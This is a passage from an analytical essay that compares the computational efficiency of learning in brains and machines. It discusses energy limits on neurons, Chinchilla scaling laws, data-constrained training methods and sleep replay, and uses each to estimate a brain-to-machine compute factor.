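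Noise can help a learner make corrections smaller than the smallest step a synapse can take. If a correction is a tenth of that step, the synapse can take a full step at random one time in ten, which is right on average. The temporary changes in synaptic caching might also accumulate small corrections until they amount to a full step. Developers face the same problem when they multiply at low precision, and many solve it by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. I expect low precision to lower M slightly at most, since machines can also train with 8-bit numbers.

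### Slow neurons

Even a fast neuron fires only a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs about a billion cycles in that time. This greatly affects how long learning takes. A machine that ran the brain's algorithm a thousand times faster would complete the 32 years of the lifetime anchor in 12 days, but it would still perform 1e24 FLOP, so its M would be 1.

Slowness does limit how many steps a brain can take in sequence. People recognise complex images in a tenth of a second to a second, and *Brain Efficiency* allows about 10 milliseconds per step, so there is enough time for a dozen to a hundred steps. A problem that needs a thousand dependent steps would take about ten seconds, while the rest of the brain keeps using operations. If those operations do nothing useful, M falls a little.

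Slow neurons can also make a brain need more examples, at least in vision. A chip is fast enough to reuse a convolutional network's shared weights at every position in an image. If the network detects edges at 1,000 positions, those weights learn from all 1,000 at once, whereas a brain has to train separate synapses for each position. Sharing weights doesn't change the number of multiplications per image, so if the network needs fewer examples, it also needs fewer FLOP. Cannell accepts that this gives machines an advantage in vision. The advantage is much smaller in speech, where successive words reach the same synapses in turn.

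Cannell thinks evolution favored slow neurons because they save energy. He estimates that a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. A fixed energy budget allows either a large, slow memory or a small, fast one, and a learner that has to remember a lifetime of experience needs the large one.

### Yudkowsky and Cannell on the brain's efficiency

Cannell developed these arguments partly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects engineered minds to beat evolved ones by wide margins. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes a 2021 passage in which Yudkowsky says that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He attributes this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before the next spike. He adds that the brain's software won't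 be even 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum.

Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3e-21 joules, so 20 watts would allow at most about 7e21 erasures a second. Cannell replies that real computers can't get near this limit. He argues that a reliable bit takes about fifty times this minimum energy, that an 8-bit analogue multiplication takes about 100,000 charge carriers, and that wires lose energy along every nanometre. By that accounting, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a conventional computer of its size could do.

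*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A computer could in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and moving a bit requires no minimum energy. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's figure for analogue multiplication is 6,000. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover the energy that represents a bit.

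*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports a calculation that contradicts Cannell's limit on wires. It describes a coaxial cable that loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the minimum he had proposed. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical". Levy and Calvert put the gap between real and ideal neural computation at a factor of 1e8, even larger than Yudkowsky's estimate. Yudkowsky therefore has the better case about fundamental limits, although practical chips may never get close to them.

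None of this affects M, because none of it changes how many FLOP a machine needs. Only the claims about software concern M:

| Claim | Measured in | What it implies for M |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: the brain is half a million times worse than the thermodynamic limit | Joules | Nothing |
| Cannell: the brain is within about tenfold of the limit for conventional computers | Joules | Nothing |
| Cannell: slow neurons make good use of a small energy budget | Joules and seconds | Nothing |
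| Yudkowsky: the brain's software is less than 1% efficient | FLOP, if efficiency means learning per operation | The lowest attainable M is below 0.01 |
| Cannell: better software has limited room to improve on the brain | FLOP | The lowest attainable M is not far below 1 |

The evidence on software is much thinner. Yudkowsky infers that the software is inefficient from biology's record with complicated things that evolved recently, but this gives no basis for choosing 1% over 10% or 50%. Cannell calls his own software argument "softer and less quantitative" than his hardware argument. He bases it on the shallowness of visual circuits, the success of brain-like networks, and comparisons of how much experience people and machines need.

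One of those comparisons contains an error. Cannell says that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, matched human champions at Go after 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. But he describes the training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, or 4 million games. The corrected figure makes the brain's advantage in learning from limited data even larger. It doesn't show which learns more from each unit of computation, because AlphaZero's network was tiny compared with a brain.

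The table lists each constraint with a judgement of its likely effect on M. It omits the thermodynamic arguments because they have no effect on M.

| Constraint on the brain | Direction of push on M | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Too little energy for frequent spikes | Up, by as much as 3 for machines that compute densely | Moderate: the direction is plausible, but the size comes from a simple model |
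| Energy cost of changing synapses | Down, if the brain delays or skips useful lessons | Weak: nobody has measured the loss |
| Synapses that fail to transmit | Down to 0.5 at worst, or no change if failed transmissions don't count | Weak |
| Noise that acts as regularisation or records uncertainty | Up | Weak: it helps mainly when data are scarce, and machines can add noise too |
| Few bits per synapse | Slightly down | Weak |
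| Few steps in sequence | Slightly down | Weak |
| Separate synapses for every position in an image | Down for vision, little change for speech | Moderate for vision, but unmeasured |
| Slow firing in itself | None | Strong: M counts operations, not seconds |

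## Adjust for many synapses and little experience

Scarce energy makes a brain fire sparingly, but the human brain still evolved to have about 1e14 synapses. A person has about 1e9 seconds in which to learn, so there are about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Language models instead have more data than parameters. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

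A second of life isn't the same unit as a token, and a synapse may count for more or less than a parameter, but no plausible conversion between these units would close a gap of about two million. People have used the contrast to argue both that M could be low, because machines may store more knowledge in each connection, and that it could be high, because brains may learn more from each experience.

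### Hinton's trillion connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on backpropagation, described the brain's position in *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, the slides for a 2014 talk: "Synapses are much cheaper than training cases." At the time he thought the brain coped well with having many synapses and few examples. He argued that random spikes act as regularisation, which keeps the brain from overfitting, or memorising chance patterns in those examples.

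By 2023 he was less sure that the brain had the better method. In an interview with the CBS journalist Scott Pelley, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knew far more than any person. He thought this suggested that the chatbot had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". If he is right, backpropagation is better than the brain's learning rule, and M should be lower.

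The usual reply is that the two learners face different problems. A network with few parameters and trillions of tokens of training data has to store a lot in each parameter. A brain has many synapses and little experience, so it does better to learn as much as possible from each experience, even if it uses its synapses inefficiently. That inefficiency doesn't show that a brain is unable to store more per synapse. The chatbot has also read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and people can't know facts they have never encountered.

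Hinton's comparison also counts connections, whereas M counts FLOP. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 6 × 1e12 × 2e13, or 1.2e26 FLOP. That is 120 times the lifetime anchor, so the model would have to know more than 120 times as much as a person to have learned more per FLOP. It may well know that many more facts. The writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, doubts that anyone alive could come near a language model on the range of questions developers use to test one. But no unit of knowledge covers both trivia and the ability to run a laboratory.

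The argument is therefore some evidence that backpropagation is no worse than the brain's learning rule. The range of 0.1 to 3 for the learning rule already includes that possibility, so a forecaster who lowers M again because chatbots know so much is counting it twice.

### The Chinchilla law

Estimating what a large network can do with little data requires a formula that covers both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

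$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2.9 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 6%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data.

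In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants. They recovered 245 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, dropped five outliers and refitted the law.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

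The original fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also rounded β to 0.28 in the paper, which by itself inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which matches the team's two other methods and Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various changes and confirmed its advice on how to split computation.

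That advice follows from the law and the rule that training takes 6ND FLOP. With a fixed budget, doubling the parameters means halving the data. The best split is the point where a 1% change in either has the same effect on the loss:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Since α and β are nearly equal, a compute-optimal model has about the same loss from too few parameters as from too little data. The law adds these two penalties, so extra parameters can remove only the parameter penalty.

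### The most that extra parameters can save

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel uses the scaling law to argue that even a network as large as a brain would need more data than a person does.

Take a compute-optimal model and call its data penalty b. By the condition above, its parameter penalty is β/α times b, so the two add up to b(1 + β/α). Now give the model infinitely many parameters. The parameter penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to the whole of that sum without making the loss any worse. The data can then shrink by a factor of

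$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the corrected constants this is 2.05 to the power 2.73, or 7.1. The original constants give 8.5. Patel rounds the answer to ten and compares it with the gap between people and models, which he estimates at between thousands and millions. Most of that gap would remain even at infinite size, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

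Patel expects other constants to give much the same answer, and a newer law supports this. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors where parameters and data are most out of proportion, which is where Patel's argument applies it. They got a better fit by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power between about 0.3 and 0.45. This changes the predicted losses, but two models with the same loss still have the same sum of penalties, so the algebra is unchanged. With their fitted constants, the largest possible saving is between 2.6-fold and 8.6-fold.

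The curve could be different without an exotic algorithm. With the corrected constants, the law predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3, and 2.89 for a network with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 tokens. The second network would match GPT-3 if β were 0.45 instead of 0.37, or if B were about six times smaller. Innate expectations, richer senses, the replay of memories or a better learning rule could shift the curve in this way. Patel's argument shows that size alone can't explain how little data people need, but not what does explain it or how much computation that takes.

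### The price of doing without data

The same law shows what a learner pays in computation when it can't get more data. Suppose a network had as many parameters as a brain has synapses and saw one token for each second of a person's 32 years of learning. Training it would take 6 × 1e14 × 1e9, or 6e23 FLOP, which is close to the lifetime anchor. Its predicted loss is

$$1.817 + \frac{482}{(10^{14})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085}{(10^{9})^{0.3658}} = 1.817 + 0.007 + 1.064 = 2.888$$

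Almost all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. A developer with plenty of text could reach the same loss with 290 million parameters and 7 billion tokens, using 1.2e19 FLOP. The larger network uses one-seventh as much data but 49,000 times as much computation.

Most of that extra cost comes at the end. The table holds the loss at 2.888 and reduces the data in steps.

| Tokens | Parameters needed | Training FLOP | Cost relative to the best split |
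|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0e9 | 2.9e8 | 1.2e19 | 1 |
| 3.5e9 (a half) | 7.3e8 | 1.5e19 | 1.3 |
| 1.75e9 (a quarter) | 5.0e9 | 5.3e19 | 4.3 |
| 1.2e9 (a sixth) | 1.3e11 | 9.1e20 | 75 |
| 1.0e9 (a seventh) | 1e14 | 6e23 | 49,000 |

Halving the data requires about a quarter more computation. With less than a seventh of the data, no number of parameters is enough. A learner close to that limit needs vast amounts of extra computation to make do with slightly less data, and one with more data can avoid nearly all of that extra computation. So if brains are short of data in this sense, a machine with plenty of text should need less computation to reach the same competence, and M should be lower.

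### Why the law can't measure a person

Taken literally, the last row would put M at about 0.00002, meaning that after a day and a half of training on the gaming card Byrnes used as his yardstick, a model with 290 million parameters could match a person. GPT-3 had 600 times as many parameters and a far lower predicted loss, and it couldn't do what an adult does, so something in the comparison must be wrong.

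One fault is that the imaginary network has far less data and far more parameters than any network in the original experiments, where the smallest dataset was 5 billion tokens and the largest model had 16 billion parameters. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped each had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models among them had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute budgets. The imaginary network has only 0.00001 tokens per parameter, so an ordinary transformer (the type of network behind current language models) would probably do even worse than the law predicts.

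People do better, which could mean that brains follow a law with different constants, or that loss is the wrong measure. People are poor at guessing the next token, and Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) notes that language models had passed them by 2022. A person's loss may be no lower than a small model's. If so, equal loss doesn't mean equal competence, and M requires equal competence.

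The law also suggests that most of the brain's synapses add little. If the imaginary network had 1e11 parameters instead of 1e14, its predicted loss would rise only from 2.89 to 2.95. It is hard to believe that evolution favored a thousand times as many synapses for so small a gain, although Gwern points out that children can lose a large part of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well.

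### Bigger brains or longer childhoods

Doubling a network's parameters costs a developer the same as doubling its training data, since either one doubles the training compute, 6ND. For an animal, a brain twice as large needs more food, while a childhood twice as long doubles the time in which it could die before reproducing. If the longer childhood reduces fitness more than the larger brain does, evolution should have made brains larger, relative to their experience, than a developer would choose.

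Knoche uses this to explain why people seem to learn from so little. On his account, a limited lifespan pushed the brain towards a very large N and a very small D, which would suit a fixed lifetime even though it would use a fixed computation budget very inefficiently. He counts 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured parameter count of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Self-driving cars are the opposite case. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and Knoche thinks this small size is a major reason the cars need so many miles of training.

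If the Chinchilla law is roughly right, size can explain only a small part of the gap. Giving a compute-optimal model 15 times as many parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about four. Byrnes objects more broadly. He grants that viewing the brain as an extremely large language model is coherent, but he doesn't believe it, because brains keep learning throughout life and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He says nobody could take a known learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Knoche agrees that a few ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of one existing game-playing system, with some ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

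The evolutionary argument survives even if the brain is nothing like a language model, because it needs only a learner that can trade size against experience. How far it lowers M depends on how lopsided the costs were. Suppose that lengthening childhood by 1% did k times as much harm to an animal's prospects as enlarging its brain by 1%. The best split for the animal then satisfies

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta}{k}\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

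With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, a learner with a k of 3 uses 2.3 times as much computation as the best split would need for the same loss. With a k of 10, it uses 23 times as much. A machine with the same learning rule and plenty of data would have an M of 0.44 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The extreme split of 1e14 parameters and 1e9 tokens would require a k of about 170, which is another sign that the constants don't fit brains.

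Nobody has measured k, and the brain's exponents are unknown. A factor between 0.04 and 1, with a central value of about 0.4, seems reasonable for the computation that brains use because experience is scarce. The central value would move the date in a forecast based on general arguments seven or eight months earlier at the growth rate Cotra assumed, or about four months earlier at the measured rate.

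This adjustment applies only where developers have plenty of data, as they do for written language. For many professional skills, according to Patel, they have to pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes, and then let the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. For those skills, developers are closer to evolution's position of having little data, so the factor should be nearer 1.

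### Training on purpose with too little data

Developers may soon face the same shortage for ordinary text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation used for training grows fourfold. Researchers have therefore started to ask how far extra computation can replace text. The paper's experiments come closest to directly testing the brain's situation.

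The simplest method is to use the same text again. Muennighoff and co-workers found in 2023 that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their result, the gains from more computation fade quickly. Their formula lets the value of each repeat decay towards zero but never below it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repetition can also do harm. They trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law, which in its simplest form is

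$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

where R is the number of repeats after the first pass, U is the number of different tokens, and P is a constant fitted to the results. Larger models overfit faster, because N is on top.

When data are scarce, the best model under the new law is larger and sees the data fewer times than under the ordinary Chinchilla law. With 500 million tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the Chinchilla optimum is 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the new law's is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted held-out text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) At fixed compute, scarce data therefore moved the best design somewhat closer to the brain's combination of many synapses and little experience.

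Lovelace and colleagues also cut the overfitting constant by about 70% with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, which matches Patel's estimate of the language a person encounters while growing up. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models kept improving, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as it would have with ordinary settings and 2.1 times as much text.

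They gained more from ensembles, training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging the models' predictions. One explanation is that text contains many useful features and a single model tends to learn only a few of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the best the researchers predicted for a single model of any size.

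| Training method | Different tokens | Training FLOP | Tokens the ordinary recipe would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim: one model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay, 8 passes | 200 million | 1.3e19 | 420 million |
| Kim: five models of 1.4 billion parameters, about 16 passes each | 200 million | 1.3e20 | 750 million |
| Kim: endless models of endless size (extrapolated) | 200 million | Unlimited | 1.03 billion |

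The FLOP figures come from the six-FLOP rule. Going from one model to five took ten times as much computation and raised the saving in data from 2.1-fold to 3.75-fold. If an ordinary run on 750 million tokens used a 600-million-parameter model and eight passes, it would take about 2e19 FLOP. The ensemble would then use six times as much computation as the ordinary run, but almost three-quarters less text.

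Running five models for every prediction also takes a lot of computation, but a developer can avoid that. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, a new model taught by a single model of the same size could outperform its teacher. Hinton suggests in his slides that a brain might get some of this benefit from random noise in its activity, which can have much the same effect as averaging a large ensemble and needs far less hardware.

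A few results look like larger savings in data. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. But even one pass through the data takes the ensemble 1.1e19 FLOP, about 36 times the 3e17 with which a compute-optimal model could learn from a billion tokens. Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving when they continued training an existing model on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, and a single model trained on 73 billion scored 39.2%. But the single model used another team's settings, and Kim and colleagues had gained four points on the small dataset by using smaller batches, so some of the 17.5-fold saving comes from better tuning.

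A different approach is to make new text out of the old. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, did this in three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the training text.
2. Take a model already trained on that text and train it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Have it write a large number of new documents, and train a fresh model on these together with the originals.

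The idea is that two documents on the same subject are related in ways that neither shows alone, and that ordinary training never uses those relations. According to Knoche, models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters did better when trained this way than when trained repeatedly on the same text. They got up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. The comparison held the number of training tokens equal but left out the computation needed to generate the new text. If the model generating the text is as large as the one being trained, each generated token takes about two FLOP per parameter on top of the six for learning from it, or a third more. The developer also has to search for pairs of related documents and train the generating model first.

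Saving data doesn't always require more computation. Knoche describes work in which Lee and co-workers first trained a model to predict about 160 million tokens of abstract patterns generated by a simple program. The model then learned real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. But Knoche expects opportunities like this to run out, and most of the data savings measured so far come from using more computation.

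### A brain-sized network with a childhood's worth of text

None of these experiments used nearly as many parameters as the brain has connections. The five-model ensemble had 7 billion parameters in total and used about one seven-thousandth of the lifetime anchor. A network with 1e14 parameters that read 200 million tokens eight times would take 9.6e23 FLOP, which is almost exactly the lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Memory is a harder problem, because at two bytes each the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes, or nearly 180 of the eight-chip servers that Knoche gives as typical for running a frontier model.

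Kim and colleagues extrapolate that even an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would learn only as much from 200 million tokens as the ordinary recipe learns from a billion. They also found that the saving stayed roughly constant from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, so there is no sign that it grows with more data. A fivefold or tenfold saving is still far less than a thousandfold. Their results support Patel more directly than the Chinchilla law does, because they allow for repetition, regularisation and ensembles, which his calculation leaves out.

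Gwern objects that such forecasts extrapolate from networks that learn in the wrong way. He proposes training a network of 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible, using large weight updates whose size rises and falls in cycles. He argues that ordinary training lets a network settle into the nearest solution that memorises well. Large updates would keep pushing it out of such solutions until it reached one that generalises, and a very large network would have more paths between solutions. He models this on grokking, in which a small network memorises a set of sums, fails new ones for a long time, and then gradually learns arithmetic. He expects the giant network to appear to be failing for most of its training, remember little of the text, and then handle hard, unfamiliar problems much as people do.

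He calls the proposal speculative, and nobody has tested it at that size. Grokking can take hours even with tiny datasets, and he admits that the full run would probably need much trial and error. He suggests starting with small networks and the hardest arithmetic problems, to see whether performance improves faster with scale than under ordinary training, even if it starts out worse. One pass by the largest version would take about 8e22 FLOP, so a dozen passes would take about as much computation as the lifetime anchor. If the trained network matched an adult, M would be about 1 for a machine trained on no more language than a child hears.

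## Count replay and sleep against machine retraining

A developer who runs short of text can train a model on the same text again, and a brain may do something similar with experience. While a rat sleeps, groups of its neurons repeat patterns of activity from when it was awake. If a brain went over each day many times, a person would have far more training data than their age suggests. That could explain why people learn from so little experience. It would matter for M if the repetition took a lot of computation.

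### How new learning overwrites old

A network with just five weights can show why networks need to revisit old material. Suppose the network predicts whether an animal can fly by adding up the weights of its active inputs. Each bird switches on one input for "bird" and another for its own species. Starting from zero, gradient descent trains the network on robins, canaries and sparrows, all with a correct answer of 1. The "bird" weight settles at 0.75 and each of these species' weights at 0.25, so all three birds score 1.

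Then the developer adds penguins, for which the right answer is 0. A penguin initially scores 0.75, all of it from the "bird" weight. If the network trains on penguins alone, training lowers the two active weights equally. "Bird" drops to 0.375, "penguin" drops to −0.375, and a penguin scores 0. But robins, canaries and sparrows now score only 0.625, although the training included no new evidence about them.

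Training on all four birds in turn avoids this. The "bird" weight ends at 0.6, the three old species weights at 0.4 each and the penguin weight at −0.6, which gives the right answer for every bird. But it takes longer. With a step size that corrects the penguin error in one presentation, mixed training needs four rounds, or 16 presentations, to bring every score within 0.02 of its target, and 12 of those presentations are of birds the network already knew.

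McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, ran the same test on a larger network that had learned facts about plants and animals. When they trained it on penguins alone, it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned about penguins more slowly but with very little damage to its earlier learning.

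People forget less than this. In a standard memory experiment, they learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive and dishtowel, then a second list with pairs such as locomotive and banana. After mastering the second list, they can still recall more than half of the first. A network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on the same task in 1989 lost almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

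One remedy is to give each item its own units. In the bird network, this would mean removing the "bird" input. Learning about penguins would then no longer interfere with what the network knows about robins, but the network would have no basis for guessing whether an unfamiliar bird can fly.

### A fast store that trains a slow learner

McClelland and his co-authors proposed that the brain avoids the problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, learns quickly and keeps memories separate. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and finds what many experiences have in common. According to this theory of complementary learning systems, a memory forms in four steps:

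1. During an experience, a compressed version of the activity in the cortex reaches the hippocampus, where large synaptic changes store it after one or a few exposures.
2. Later, when the person recalls the event, rests or sleeps, part of the pattern returns. The hippocampus fills in the remainder and reactivates the cortex.
3. Each reactivation changes the cortical synapses slightly. Reactivations of other memories, and new experience, come in between.
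4. After enough repetitions, the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

The best evidence for such a transfer comes from brain damage. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus of a patient known as HM, he couldn't remember events from the weeks and months before the operation but seemed to remember much earlier ones. In some severe cases, the memory loss covers 15 years or more. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance when tested on their memory of it, while rats that lost it some time afterwards did much better. Simple fading can't explain this, because the older memories survived better than the newer ones.

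Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give two reasons for the cortex to learn slowly. A single experience may be unrepresentative, and small changes let the cortex average over many experiences. The best change to one connection also depends on all the others, which are still changing. They accept later evidence that the cortex can learn quickly when a new fact fits what it already knows. The bird network behaves the same way. Training it only on the fact that wrens fly would change the "bird" weight by 0.125, a third as much as learning about penguins did.

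### What sleeping animals replay

The second and third steps require the hippocampus to repeat earlier activity. Many hippocampal neurons in rats are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once and found that cells that fired together during exploration also fired together in the sleep afterwards, but not in the sleep before. These reactivations occur mostly during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of synchronised activity that last about a tenth of a second.

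The cells often fire in the order in which the rat passed through their places, but much faster. Kumaran and colleagues estimate a speed-up of about 20-fold. *Electrical Synapses Contribute to Sleep‐Dependent Declarative Memory Retention* gives 5- to 10-fold, and *Targeted memory reactivation elicits temporally compressed reactivation linked to spindles* reports 3- to 20-fold when cues triggered the replay. The compression helps learning because it brings spikes that were seconds apart close enough together to change a synapse.

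Interrupting ripples in sleeping rats impairs their memory. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* also cites a study in which prolonging ripples improved memory and cutting them short impaired it. But interrupting a ripple stops everything that happens during it, whether or not the cells were replaying anything.

Ripples and replay don't always occur together. Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, let rats explore a new maze, then either let them sleep or kept them awake for five hours. The sleepless rats had at least as many ripples, but only 19% of those ripples traced a path through the maze, compared with 27% in the rats that slept. When the sleepless rats were then allowed to sleep, the figure was still only 17%. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*,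 found that in awake rats that had paused to eat, about 20% of replays came without a ripple or any other burst of firing, so a count based only on ripples would miss them.

It is less certain that replay teaches the cortex anything. *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, a sceptical review from 2017, found no evidence that replaying sequences was critical for forming new memories. *Electrical Synapses* reports that drugs that block the main receptors involved in strengthening synapses did not stop people from consolidating memories for facts and events during sleep. If replay works by changing synapses, it must be able to do so without those receptors.

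### Mixed evidence on interleaving

The theory also requires the sleeping brain to mix old memories with new ones. Abbaspoor, Aljishi and Hoffman (2026), in *Experience reorganizes content-specific memory traces in macaques*, recorded from two monkeys that had learned sequences of pictures on the same day, the day before, or more than two weeks earlier. During sleep, groups of neurons tied to the older sequences reactivated more strongly and more often than groups tied to the new ones, so replay wasn't limited to newly learned material. However, the monkeys had also practised the old sequences that day, and the same groups had been more active during the practice, so the result doesn't show that the brain selects old memories for replay in order to protect them.

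The brain may not mix old and new memories at random. Castelli, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain*, found two kinds of ripple in mice, one that brings in recent patterns and one that carries the core of earlier ones. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) considers whether different substates of sleep handle different memories and so keep them from interfering. In the bird network, the order of training matters little as long as the old birds keep appearing.

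Replay in people seems less faithful to the original order of events. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They looked for neurons that responded to pictures of one particular person or object, made up a story from those pictures, and had each patient learn it in the evening. During slow-wave sleep, neurons for different parts of the story tended to fire together, especially during ripples, but they didn't follow the story's order. Of 28 pairs of hippocampal neurons with a reliable firing order, only 11 matched the story, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

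That is a small sample, and other human recordings show ordered replay. *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex* found it during both waking rest and light sleep in people who had practised a sequence of four targets. Niediek and his colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kind of cell. A rat's place cells may already tend to fire in a certain order before the rat enters a maze, and that order then comes to represent the maze. A human neuron that represents a particular person, by contrast, already did so before the story began.

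### Count the extra passes

These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much of a person's waking experience the brain goes over again in sleep:

$$\text{extra passes} = \frac{\text{hours asleep}}{\text{hours awake}} \times r \times f \times d \times c$$

Here r is the number of ripples per second of sleep, f is the fraction of ripples that carry a replay, d is the length of each replay in seconds, and c is the compression. With eight hours of sleep and 16 awake, the first term is 0.5. An answer of 1 would mean the brain replays the equivalent of the whole day every night.

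| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripples per second | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fraction carrying a replay | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Length of a replay, in seconds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Compression | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra passes | 0.003 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Waking experience replayed over 32 years | 6 weeks | 4 years | 48 years |

The middle and high columns use the ripple rate that Giri and colleagues measured in rats, which fell from 0.57 to 0.46 per second as the animals slept. The low column uses the human rate from *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation*, about three per minute. The true human rate could be higher, because an electrode in a patient records from only a small part of the hippocampus. The replay fraction of 0.27 comes from the stronger ripples in rats, while the high column counts every ripple as a replay. The replay length of 0.3 seconds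 fits the replays that Widloski and Foster recorded, though some lasted a full second. All three totals leave out replay during waking rest. Four hours of rest a day at the same replay rate would raise them by half.

On the high estimate, replay adds 1.5 extra passes over a childhood's data. If every replayed second were worth as much as a new one, that would be equivalent to having two and a half times as much data. Patel put the gap between people and language models at a factor of thousands or more, so replay spread evenly over a person's life explains very little of it.

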